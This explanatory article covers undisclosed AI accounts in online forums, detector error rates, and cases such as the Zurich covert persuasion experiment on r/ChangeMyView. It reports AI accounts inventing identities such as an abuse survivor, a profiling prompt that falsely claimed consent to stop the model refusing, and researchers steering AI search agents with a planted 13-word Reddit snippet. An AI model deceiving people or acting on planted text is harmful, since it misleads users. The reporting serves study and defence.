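# Undisclosed AI participants in online discussion and the problem of false attribution

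## What an undisclosed AI participant is, and the two ways to misjudge one

An undisclosed AI participant is an account or a comment in an online discussion whose words come wholly or mostly from an AI system, without anyone telling readers. Automated posting is older than chatbots. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) dates the earliest bot comment in its records to February 2007 on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of user-run communities. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, have since made it easy to produce fluent replies on almost any subject, and readers of a thread usually have little more than the text and a username to judge by. They can mistake a program's words for a person's, or a person's words for a program's. Both errors are called false attribution.

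Both mistakes have happened on Reddit. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran AI-powered accounts in r/ChangeMyView, a community where people post an opinion, invite strangers to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a reply that shifts their view. The accounts collected 137 deltas, according to The Decoder. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' abstract, reports that no user ever raised the concern that AI might have written the comments. The opposite happened to Jenny Campbell, a deaf Reddit user with an informal background in mental health. Campbell wrote a careful reply of about three paragraphs to a stranger who had asked for help, and someone soon responded that the comment was AI, as Campbell recalls in WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot*.

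### Four situations that people call "a bot"

Accusers and moderators often use one word, "bot", for situations that have little in common.

An autonomous account is one where software reads the discussion, picks what to answer, and writes and posts the reply, with no person approving each comment. Pure examples are hard to identify. The Zurich accounts came close: software chose the posts, drafted sixteen candidate replies to each, ranked them and posted the winner after a random delay. But a researcher reviewed every comment, and the team called the accounts "semi-automated". Sun and colleagues recount that earlier Twitter researchers called such mixtures "cyborgs". Even on Moltbook, a social network built for AI agents, people steer a good deal of the activity. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) cites earlier work that found evidence of human influence on 54.8% of the site's agents.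 *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) sorted 226,938 Moltbook posts by topic and traced some topics entirely to human-influenced accounts, including one made up of 118 identical posts with the slogan "No more humans".

In the next situation, a person runs the account, reads the thread, asks a chatbot for a reply and pastes it in. Search Engine Journal's *Reddit CEO Says LLMs 'Would Not Exist' Without Reddit Data* quotes Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, on this kind of comment: "Certainly feels like a bot, but there's a human behind the idea." The AI-generated comment is an undisclosed AI participant unless the person discloses it, even though nobody has automated the account. The forum LessWrong, for instance, had a disclosure policy in 2025 that let users include unpolished AI-written passages if they labelled them, put them in a collapsible section and made sure the post made sense without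 them.

A person may also write the comment and use a model only to correct, reword or translate it. The result is AI-edited text, which does not count as an undisclosed AI participant as long as the words remain mostly the person's. The difference between edited and generated text is a matter of degree. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, an essay on the mathematics of AI-text detection, describes one writer who asks for grammar corrections, another who takes an outline from the model but writes every sentence, and a third who rebuilds every paragraph of a machine draft. Translation is the hardest case to classify because the model picks every word, but it belongs with editing because a person composed the original. Detectors, the programs that score how likely a text is to be AI-generated, do not reliably separate edited text from generated text. In the tests of *Why AI Detection Fails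 for Academic Integrity* (2026), the commercial detector Pangram flagged 64–80% of research abstracts that a model had only refined. Some forums ban both kinds of text. The guidelines of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, bar "generated comments or AI-edited comments".

A declared bot is an automated account that openly identifies itself as one. The best known on Reddit is AutoModerator, the site's official moderation program, which applies rules that each community's moderators configure and has commented more than 600 million times since July 2015. Many declared bots use no language model, but those that do can still be useful. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) found that its bot widened the range of arguments people made even when it was openly AI. A declared bot is not an undisclosed AI participant, however much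 of its text a model writes, because it misleads nobody about what it is.

### The account and the words

Whether a person is posting from an account is a separate question from whether a person wrote the words. For example, a person can paste in a chatbot's reply, and a script can repost old comments that people wrote.

Evidence about the account comes from behaviour and from checks on the user. Reddit looks at signals such as how quickly an account writes or posts, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Slashdot, and under a March 2026 policy it can ask a suspicious account to prove that a person is there. One way is a passkey, a login credential that the user unlocks with a physical action. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) explains that a passkey indicates that a human was probably involved, but that one person could use the same passkey for many accounts. A passkey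 is not evidence of who or what wrote the posts. Huffman wants the checks to confirm that a real person is directing the activity, even if that person uses an AI agent, and Reddit has no sitewide rule against AI-written text. The Zurich accounts might have passed such a check, because a researcher was available to complete it.

Behaviour can also make a person look like a bot. *On the Internet no-one knows you're not a bot* (Graham and Carlon, 2026) studies repetitive, bot-like posting on Reddit and points out that people do it by hand as well as with software.

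Evidence about the words is different, and includes style, a detector's score, earlier drafts, and the writer's ability to explain what a sentence meant. Schnell argues that people move too easily from the weakest of this evidence to the strongest conclusion. On a forum, a reader notices that a comment resembles what models produce, then infers that a model did produce it, that this user pasted it in, and that the user broke a rule. Each inference needs evidence from outside the comment. In Campbell's case a passkey would not have helped, since the accusers might have accepted that a person held the account and still insisted that the person was pasting model output.

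Schnell also notes that a detector has to work with a finished text, whereas an interrogator can ask follow-up questions and choose each one based on the previous answer. The best possible test with such questioning is at least as good as the best one without it. A forum reader can ask follow-up questions too, but a user who pasted in an AI-written comment can do the same with the reply.

### False positives, false negatives and precision

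A false positive is human text, or a human account, that a reader or a tool judges to be AI. A false negative is AI text, or an AI account, that passes as human. Campbell's comment was a false positive and the Zurich comments were false negatives. Both terms apply to readers' hunches as well as to software, but software's errors are easier to measure. Sensitivity is the share of AI texts that a tool correctly flags. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags.

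Most detectors produce a score and flag whatever lies above a threshold. Raising the threshold spares more human writers and lets more AI text through; lowering it does the reverse. No threshold removes both errors so long as some texts could have come from either source. Schnell puts this exactly. Suppose that half of all texts are human and half are AI-generated, and that a perfect judge knows how likely each source is to produce any given text. The lowest average error rate that this judge can reach is

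lowest error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sources are. It is 0 if people and models produce the same texts with the same probabilities, and the judge can then do no better than a coin toss. It is 1 only if every text that one source might produce is impossible for the other. A comment that reads "Thanks, that worked" plainly fails this condition. A longer text can carry more evidence and never carries less, which is a reason to expect more trouble with forum comments than with essays.

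Sensitivity and the false positive rate describe how a tool behaves when someone already knows who wrote the text. A moderator looking at a flag needs the reverse, the chance that a flagged comment really is AI-generated. That quantity is precision, and it depends on prevalence, the share of all comments in the place that are AI-generated. For prevalence p, sensitivity s and false positive rate f:

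precision = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

The share of all comments that are AI-generated and flagged is p × s, and the share that are human-written and flagged is (1 − p) × f. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both.

In a hypothetical forum with 10,000 comments, 500 are AI-generated, a prevalence of 5%. A detector with 90% sensitivity would flag 450 of the AI comments and miss 50. Its false positive rate determines how many of the 9,500 human comments it wrongly flags.

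| False positive rate | AI comments flagged | Human comments flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 1% | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 450 | about 1 | 99.8% |

Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI comments and 5% of human ones. On this forum, slightly more than half of the comments it flags are human, because there are 19 human comments for every AI one. A flag is more likely right than wrong only if the detector flags AI comments at more than 19 times the rate it flags human ones, and here the ratio is only 18. The table holds sensitivity fixed to simplify the comparison. With a real detector, raising the threshold to lower the false positive rate also means missing more AI comments.

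The same detector, with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, is less trustworthy in forums where AI text is rare. In a forum of 10,000 comments, 99% of its flags are correct if half the comments are AI-generated, and 83% are correct at 5% prevalence, as in the table. At 1% prevalence the figure is 48%, because the detector catches 90 AI comments and wrongly flags 99 human ones. If only ten of the comments are AI-generated, about 8% of flags are correct. Schnell finds the same pattern with a hypothetical detector that has 95% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate, whose precision is about 16% if 1% of essays are AI-generated and 95% if half are. A moderator therefore cannot read precision off a vendor's accuracy figure or a verdict of "98% AI-generated". The percentage in such a verdict may be a rescaled model score or the portion of the text that looks machine-made, and it becomes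 the probability that AI wrote the comment only under some assumption about prevalence.

Some of these quantities are harder to measure than others. Researchers can measure the false positive rate on writing that predates modern chatbots, where every flag is an error, as *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) did with web pages from before 2022. Measuring sensitivity requires a sample of AI text that resembles what people actually post. Researchers can only estimate prevalence on a live forum, and they usually rely on a detector to do so. Measured false positive rates also vary widely, from very low for two commercial detectors on the essays in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) to 81.4% for one public detector on the Kazakh passages in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026).

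### Who pays for each error

A false positive harms one identifiable person. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reported for NPR that writers who say detectors wrongly flagged them worry about their reputations and about losing work. Lizabeth (2026), in *I'm Deleting Substack Because of AI*, describes writing a post in a notes app, shortening its sentences after the newsletter platform's detector flagged it, and still getting a score of 67% AI. Months later the detector rated the same text 100% human, but by then Lizabeth had already felt insulted and humiliated.

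A low error rate per comment also adds up for someone who comments a lot. At a 1% false positive rate, a person who posts 200 comments has about an 87% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once, if errors are random. They probably are not, because someone whose ordinary style resembles a model's will be suspected repeatedly while most people never are. Campbell's profile showed roughly a dozen self-defences in five months. Campbell has since stopped using em dashes and started putting deliberate mistakes into comments.

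False negatives harm many readers, each of them slightly. A person who changes their mind after a conversation with a program has lost something even if the argument was sound, because invented personal experience may have been part of what persuaded them. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, examined 1,532 of the Zurich comments and found that 42.9% adopted an identity, such as a profession or a personal experience. The community also suffers if its members stop assuming that they are talking to each other.

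People wrongly accused of being AI complain publicly, but people fooled by an undisclosed AI seldom do, because they don't know it happened. Estimates based on public complaints will therefore include the false positives but miss most of the false negatives. Tom Bartlett, who covered the Zurich experiment for The Atlantic, told NPR (2025) that if the researchers had not revealed it, "I don't think any of us would know." Sun and colleagues built their list of 3,389 Reddit bots from accounts that users had publicly rated with the replies "good bot" and "bad bot", and they acknowledge that it probably undercounts covert, malevolent bots.

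## The University of Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView

The Zurich accounts became known because the researchers who ran them told the moderators of r/ChangeMyView after the experiment ended, and the moderators told the public. Outsiders could then read the researchers' draft results and an archive of the comments, which is rare for a deployment of this kind.

### The forum and its delta

r/ChangeMyView had almost four million users at the time. Its rules require every direct reply to a post to challenge at least one aspect of the poster's view, while replies further down a thread may agree. Posters award a delta by typing "!delta" in answer to a comment.

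A delta can mean much less than a full change of mind. The Decoder describes it as a mark for an argument that changed or significantly challenged the poster's perspective. *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers' withdrawn draft, reproduces a discussion in which a user wanted higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects and gave a delta to someone who suggested raising pay for all teachers instead.

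Deltas appeal to persuasion researchers because people award them in public, on subjects they chose themselves, whereas participants in laboratory studies are often paid and know that researchers are observing them.

### How the accounts worked

A language model first screened new posts and dropped any that required knowing about events after December 2023, the knowledge cutoff of the oldest model in use. The software then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions, balancing the conditions by topic and reading difficulty.

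In the generic condition, the researchers gave the models that wrote the replies only the post's title and text. In the personalized condition, they also supplied another model's guesses at the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and political orientation, based on the person's last 100 posts and comments. Both conditions used three chat models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The "community aligned" condition used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on comments that had won deltas before the experiment.

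The software chose among the sixteen candidate replies to each post by running a knockout tournament in which a language model judged each pair. It then waited a random time before posting, typically around 15 minutes and always between 10 minutes and three hours.

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* prints the instructions for the profiling model, which direct it to look for clues such as regional slang, mentions of local sports teams and references to first jobs. The instructions also contain the false statement "The users participating in this study have provided informed consent". They then tell the model not to worry about ethics or privacy, so the researchers probably included the false statement to stop the model from refusing.

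The researchers tried to launch 34 accounts, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). Within two weeks, 21 were shadow-banned, meaning they could still read and post but nobody else could see their posts. The researchers said the other 13 made 10 to 15 posts a day, compared with about 7,000 a day on the whole forum. That must be their combined output, because the moderators' total of about 1,700 comments over four months works out to roughly 14 a day.

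Counts of the comments vary. The Decoder reports 1,783, and the archive that Jaidka and Ahmed analysed holds 1,532 comments from 33 accounts in 1,515 threads. The researchers' draft covers replies to 1,061 posts because they wrote it while the experiment was still running.

### The claim that AI out-argued people

The researchers compared each condition with a human baseline, the share of ordinary users' direct replies that earned a delta at any point in the conversation that followed. They also ranked each condition against individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment, and against the "experts" among them, who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

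| Condition | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% | – | – |

By these figures, the AI replies won deltas three to six times as often as human replies did. The researchers wrote that the personalized replies were approaching thresholds that experts associate with existential risk from AI.

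The comparison among the three AI conditions is the sound part of the design because the researchers randomly assigned posts to them. After exclusions, the draft covers 478 posts, or about 160 per condition if the split was even, so the gap between 18.0% for personalized replies and 16.8% for generic ones amounts to about two deltas. That is not good evidence that profiling the posters, which moderators objected to especially strongly, made the replies more persuasive. Training a model on past winning comments seems to have made its replies less persuasive.

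The comparison with people is much weaker. The software never assigned a post to a human writer, so nobody knows what a person would have achieved on the same posts with similar effort. The baseline pools every direct reply on the forum, including hasty ones, and crowding lowers it further. If thirty people answer a post and the poster awards one delta, the human success rate there is 3.3%, however good the winning argument was. An AI reply already selected from sixteen candidates should do better than that average. The researchers did check that replying quickly could not explain the result, and their ranking against experts at least compares the AI with people who take the forum seriously. But the AI accounts could claim whatever personal background suited the argument, which an honest expert cannot do.

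Thread selection is another problem. The researchers dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts because someone had deleted them. The deletions came after the AI replied, so they could depend on how the discussion went, and a poster who loses interest and deletes a thread has probably awarded few deltas. The researchers also left out posts about recent events for the AI, but they do not report applying either exclusion to the human baseline.

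A rough calculation suggests that this selection accounts for only part of the AI's lead. The three rates imply about 70 deltas on the 478 surviving posts. If the deleted posts had produced none, the AI's rate would be 70 in 1,061, or 6.6%. The Decoder's totals for the whole experiment, 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, give 7.7%. Both figures are between two and three times the average human rate, rather than up to six times.

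Nobody verified that the accounts awarding deltas belonged to people. Jaidka and Ahmed recount that, after the disclosure, members of the forum asked how the researchers could know that the posters were not other automated accounts. The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) points out that the analysis also assumes nobody else commenting on the forum was using AI to sharpen their arguments. The researchers report no follow-up to see whether posters kept their new views.

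The general direction of the result is still plausible. Christian Tarsney, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic that laboratory experiments had also found AI more persuasive than most humans. The Zurich figures do little to make that finding more precise.

### Whether anyone noticed

The researchers stated that no user raised the possibility of AI. The Decoder's account agrees, and none of the contemporary reports mentions a user who did. But readers can suspect a comment without replying, so the lack of public accusations doesn't show that nobody suspected AI. The researchers also reviewed each comment, which gave them a chance to catch obvious giveaways.

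Reddit's own systems detected the accounts better than its users did. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, a company spokesperson said Reddit had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure, which fits the 21 shadow bans among 34 accounts. The other 13 accounts escaped the early bans and kept posting, and Reddit did not connect the accounts it caught with a university experiment. The bans did not alert anyone on the forum, because other users cannot see a shadow ban.

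### What the accounts wrote

The moderators published a list of the accounts, and Reddit allowed them to release an archive of the comments. Some of the invented identities were distressing. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes an account that described itself as a male survivor of statutory rape and told a detailed story about being 15. Another wrote "as a Black man" to criticise the Black Lives Matter movement, and another claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The Decoder found an account that claimed to have been a surrogate mother while arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy.

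Jaidka and Ahmed measured how common this was by having a language model, Llama 3.3, label each comment according to fixed definitions. The AI accounts adopted an identity in 42.9% of comments and "targeted" one in 46.1%, meaning that they referred to characteristics such as the other person's age, religion or politics. They did at least one of these in 67.2% of comments.

They labelled appeals to authority separately. In 64.7% of comments, the account relied on personal experience it could not have had. This category is wider than adopting an identity, since someone can claim to have met many construction workers without claiming to be one. Formal credentials appeared in only 3.9% of comments. Readers on an anonymous forum cannot check either kind of claim.

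Earlier studies of the forum suggest that people argue differently from the covert accounts. Most human counter-arguments in those studies claimed no authority, and the rest relied more on experience than on outside sources. The covert accounts almost always claimed some authority, and they cited outside material such as laws and research in 74.8% of comments, even more often than they cited experience. They also disagreed with the other person in 93.3% of comments, whereas people in the earlier studies agreed and disagreed about equally often.

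The figures for the AI comments are more reliable than this contrast with human behaviour. Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of the identity labels by hand and found no systematic errors, but for human behaviour they relied on other studies with other samples. They say that comparing the AI comments with human comments from the same threads is a priority for future work. Some of the disagreement may also come from the forum's rule that direct replies must challenge the post.

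They also looked for cues that invite hasty reasoning. The most frequent, found in 43.8% of comments, was a single vivid case offered as evidence of how common something is. There is no human rate to compare these figures with, and people also argue from anecdotes, so the figures are little help in judging whether the AI was unusually manipulative.

Nobody can trace a comment in the archive to the model that wrote it or to its experimental condition, so the archive cannot show whether one model invented more biographies than another. The Decoder suggested that the false identities belonged to the personalized condition, but if each condition supplied about a third of the comments, that cannot fully explain the 42.9% figure. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed only the text and did not match comments to deltas, so their analysis does not show whether the invented biographies made the arguments more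 persuasive.

### From private disclosure to public dispute

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025 and asked to tell the forum's members what had happened. One moderator told The Atlantic that the team seemed surprised by the hostile reaction. The moderators asked for an apology and a promise not to publish, and the researchers refused.

The moderators also complained to the university. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the university's reply. The ethics commission of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had investigated and issued a formal warning to the principal investigator. It would not try to stop publication, which it considered outside its remit, and said that the project yielded important insights and that the risks, including trauma, were minimal.

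After more than a month of these exchanges, the moderators made the experiment public on 26 April. Their post drew about 1,500 comments. Two days later Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Reddit banned the accounts and told Research Live that it had improved its detection tools. About a year later, it introduced a wider policy of asking suspicious accounts to prove that a person is present.

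Within days, the researchers dropped their plan to publish, ended all use of the dataset and offered the community a "full and deeply felt apology". They have remained anonymous. One of them wrote to Giovanni Spitale, a scholar at the same university, that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

The university disputes that the project was its own. It told Swissinfo, for *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards, and that no Zurich researcher or student worked on it while it ran. Its ethics commission had nonetheless warned the principal investigator. The canton's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling of Reddit users but had not opened a formal inquiry when Swissinfo reported, partly because it was unclear whether to investigate the institution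 or the individuals.

### The argument over ethics

The researchers argued in their defence that "an unaware setting was necessary" because people who know they are in a persuasion study may react differently, and someone who wants to manipulate voters will not label the accounts or ask permission. An experiment with labelled AI messages would not have tested that kind of covert persuasion. They also chose a forum where people invite arguments against their own opinions, kept their share of its traffic tiny, read every comment before it was posted and disclosed the experiment when it was over. They admitted breaking the forum's ban on undisclosed AI comments and argued that the importance of the subject justified it.

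Research ethics does allow this kind of argument. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, sets out when a study can go ahead without consent. The risk must be no greater than that of daily life, there must be no other way to answer the question, and the knowledge must be worth the drawbacks. The researchers must also tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data.

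The experiment may not have met several of these conditions. Hurst thinks that using an account posing as a trauma therapist probably made the experiment more than low-risk, since people do not share traumatic events in everyday life, though she grants that a committee might not have foreseen this. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, pointed to the forum's reaction as evidence that harm had already occurred. The researchers maintained that none of the comments advocated harmful positions. However, The Decoder reports that one account argued for killing people born with severe disabilities, which casts doubt on how effective the human review was.

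It is less clear whether the researchers could have used another method. The moderators pointed to research by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without approaching its users. That method avoids the deception, but it cannot show how unsuspecting people respond in a live conversation, which supports the researchers' position. However, their design answered their own question badly because, without a human control group, it could not establish how much better than people the AI was. This weakens the claim that the knowledge justified the deception. Dominique Sprumont, who presides over the research ethics commission of the Swiss canton of Vaud, told Swissinfo that "Bad science is bad ethics" and called the project's scientific quality more than dubious.

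Other objections concern people whom the study would not have asked for consent. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) lists among those wronged the marginalised groups that the accounts impersonated, the forum as a place for civil debate, and other scientists, who depend on public trust. The coalition adds that companies use such scandals to justify shutting out independent researchers. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they did not.

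The researchers' case for secrecy is weakest with regard to the moderators. The experiment arguably required keeping the accounts secret from the posters, but a handful of moderators could have known about them while everyone else remained unaware. Hurst compares the moderators to school administrators, whose permission a researcher needs before studying the pupils. The moderators say they would have refused. That explains why the researchers did not ask, but a likely refusal does not remove the need for permission. According to Retraction Watch, the forum has taken part in several other studies and welcomes researchers who approach it beforehand.

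The researchers wrote that the university's ethics committee had approved their approach and accepted that prior consent was impractical. However, according to the university, the committee reviewed the proposal in April 2024, before the experiment began, called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. The committee has since said that it intends to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before experiments on them begin.

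## Undisclosed AI posts by a forum owner, marketers and lobbyists

Forum owners, marketers and lobbyists who post AI-written text have little reason to reveal it afterwards, unlike the Zurich researchers. Outsiders usually have to infer what happened from traces in the data or from comments that look wrong, and the evidence varies widely.

### PhysicsForums

Greg Bernhardt founded PhysicsForums in 2001 as a teenager, and people have mostly used it to give students hints on physics homework. One member, ravenprp, was an electrical engineering student who joined in September 2006 and last logged in seven months later. A copy of the student's profile saved in 2019 lists 74 posts, but by 2025 the profile listed 2,891. The added posts present ravenprp as a structural engineer, a biologist, a medical physicist and a hiring manager at a chemical plant. One, dated 2007, presents ravenprp as a language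 model made by OpenAI, which was founded in 2015.

In 2025, two writers with no connection to PhysicsForums plotted a random sample of 30,000 of its posts and looked for post numbers that were out of order. The forum numbers posts in sequence, so a post with a high number and an early date must have entered the database later than its date implies. Some had innocent explanations. For example, the site had imported about 150,000 older posts from another forum in 2022, and moderators sometimes split threads or restore deleted posts. After setting those aside, the writers estimated that about 115,000 posts were AI-generated and backdated. These posts entered the database in waves between March 2023 and February 2024, under the names of at least 110 members, and made up 1.6% of all posts on the site and 3% of the words.

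The numbering is strong evidence of when a post entered the database, and it does not depend on anyone's sense of what AI writing sounds like, but it cannot show that a model wrote the post. The evidence for that is the content and Bernhardt's statement to the writers that the backdated answers were an internal test. Bernhardt said the test was of a bot meant to answer threads that had gone more than a year without a reply, and that it had failed. Bernhardt also said that the site had tried AI answers from "test accounts" and had not documented them well.

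This explanation confirms the use of AI but does not explain why the test accounts belonged to real members. It also does not fit every thread, since the one in which ravenprp claimed to be a language model, about a graphing calculator, already contained posts by two other people. The site had also hidden the affected members from its search suggestions and removed the profile links from their posts, which made the impossible dates harder to notice.

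One member nearly uncovered the practice in November 2024, after seeing that a user called Azntoon had posted in 2022 despite last logging in a decade earlier. The members who discussed it attributed the discrepancy to a database fault.

Readers of these threads credited real people with words they had never written. Some of those words were also wrong. A post under Bernhardt's own name denied that 0.999… equals 1, and a generated list of questions and answers in the calculator thread described functions that are not in the calculator's manual. The posts may have harmed the members' reputations, but this is hard to document because most of the members had left long ago and the writers had no way to contact them. Few people may have seen the posts. The writers found only three archived PhysicsForums posts shared on Twitter during 2024, one of which was AI-written.

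### Product promotion on Reddit

According to Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, brands are planting stealth marketing on Reddit partly because they want chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini to mention them. OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, both have deals to use Reddit's content.

Hal Triedman, Tingwei Zhang and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell University tested how much added text it takes to manipulate "deep research" agents, AI tools that search the web and write an answer with citations. They altered Reddit comments after an agent had retrieved them but before it used them. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* gives an example from a community about food in Austin, Texas. The researchers added a sentence recommending a restaurant called Sol Azteca to one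 comment. When they then asked for the best Mexican restaurants near Austin, the model recommended Sol Azteca and linked to the Reddit thread. A 13-word snippet was often enough, particularly if it closely resembled the question.

The researchers did not post on the live site, because they thought polluting it would be unethical. Their results show that the technique can work, but not how often companies use it. The technique does not require AI-written text, since a marketer can type 13 words by hand. Zhang told 404 Media that such a comment is hard to distinguish from an ordinary user's recommendation.

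Real examples come mainly from moderators. A moderator of r/biohackers, a health and self-experimentation community, believes that the makers of PepPal, an app for tracking peptide doses, posed there as a user worried about high cholesterol. The post included screenshots of the app, and once it had attracted comments, the poster added a link, saying people kept asking for it. The moderator also said that the promoters had used bots to post sequences of comments. 404 Media's report of these claims includes no admission by the company. The harm to the community is better established, because r/biohackers has banned all discussion of peptides after promotional posts became overwhelming.

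Reddit published figures on spam in July 2026, the largest of which is 23 million spam views a day. PPC Land explains that these are views of content that Reddit would otherwise have shown to users. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* adds that the company's systems catch roughly 25,000 posts and comments a day and revoke close to two million inauthentic votes. None of these figures separates AI-written spam from spam that a person typed or a simple script copied, and none isolates marketing aimed at chatbots.

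These figures also count only the spam that Reddit stopped. Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*, treats the 23 million as a sign of a significant increase in inauthentic activity, but a company that improves its filters will report more blocked spam even if the amount of spam stays the same. Reddit also reported a 20% fall in users' exposure to spam. Engadget says the fall was between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, whereas Hutchinson describes it as a change over a year. Either way, Reddit can measure exposure only to spam it eventually recognises, so a campaign it never identifies would not affect the figure.

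### Responses to public consultations

In October 2023 the UK government opened a consultation on smoking and youth vaping, including whether to restrict disposable vapes. It received 118,756 responses in eight weeks. The government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) attributes 90,835 of these to bots and bases its analysis on the remaining 27,921.

In October 2026, Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath published a short study of the episode in *Tobacco Control*, using a freedom of information request to find out what the flagged responses contained. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that all of them contained only multiple-choice answers. All but two answered just three questions, and over 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. If officials had counted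 every response, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions. Without the flagged responses, 79.6% supported them.

Some news reports, including Bowthorpe's *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'* (2026) and one in The Guardian, attributed the responses to AI bots. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) refers only to automated responses, which is all the evidence supports. The responses were three ticked boxes with no written text, which a short script can produce, so they were not undisclosed AI participants in the sense used here.

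It is harder to judge whether all 90,835 responses were automated. Officials flagged responses whose data did not fit the path a person would take through the form by hand. They said many were duplicates, sent at high frequency from a small number of IP addresses. They called the identification unambiguous but did not disclose their exact methods. When Maani and Gilmore asked for the full set of responses, the department refused because of the cost. It also withheld metadata under freedom of information exemptions, so the researchers could not check the classification.

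A campaign website that collects clicks from real people and submits answers for them could cause false positives. It would also send identical answers to a few questions quickly from one server, and its users might well have heard of the consultation on social media, as the flagged respondents said they had. Nobody has shown that this happened here, but campaign responses are common. Maani and Gilmore note that they made up 665,989 of the 668,433 responses to an earlier UK consultation on plain tobacco packaging.

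Errors of this kind would have to be very common to change the result. Based on the published percentages, supporters of restrictions outnumbered opponents by roughly 16,500 among the accepted responses, so about 18% of the flagged responses would have to come from real opponents for the two sides to be level.

The attempt did little documented damage because officials removed the responses before drawing conclusions and the ban went ahead. Maani and Gilmore think the pattern suggests a coordinated campaign and is consistent with past efforts by the tobacco industry, but they could not attribute it to anyone.

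In 2026, the European Commission received 88,000 contributions in a month to a consultation on revising its tobacco rules, some of them written by AI. Similar consultations usually draw fewer than 1,000. Two Dutch newsrooms, Pointer and NOS, ran about 65,000 of the Commission's contributions through the AI detector Pangram. The National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026) gives the AI-generated share as 35%, while DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* gives it as about 30%.

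The journalists traced most of these responses to a tool from Philip Morris International, the tobacco company. Tobacco shops displayed posters with the slogan "Your Voice Your Choice", a code for customers to scan, and the company's name in small print. The tool asked a few questions and wrote a first-person statement for the customer to send to the Commission. Only one of the eleven concerns that customers could select favoured stricter regulation. In at least 50 cases, the tool added arguments against regulation that the customer had not selected. Like the PhysicsForums members, these customers were credited with opinions they had not expressed, although they submitted the text themselves.

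Pangram's percentage alone would be weak evidence of an organised campaign, because the detector also flags much text that a model has only polished. The case is stronger because journalists could examine the tool itself, which Philip Morris defended by saying "We are committed to facilitating participation" (quoted in Torbidoni, 2026). DutchNews' *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules* reports that the Dutch advertising watchdog reprimanded the company for breaking the ban on tobacco advertising. The ruling does not settle whether people may submit AI-written text to a consultation, because it concerns the advertising.

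Campaigns like these also make it easier to dismiss real opponents. An opinion article in The Critic, a British magazine, defends the 18,480 people who responded to an EU consultation on tobacco taxes, after the Dutch writer Rutger Bregman called such respondents "corporate sock puppets". The article notes that the taxes would affect tens of millions of people and that a 2018 consultation on daylight saving time drew 4.6 million responses. This does not prove that every response was genuine, but a large or one-sided turnout is weak evidence of automation without something like the server records that UK officials had.

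### Spam comments on Archive of Our Own

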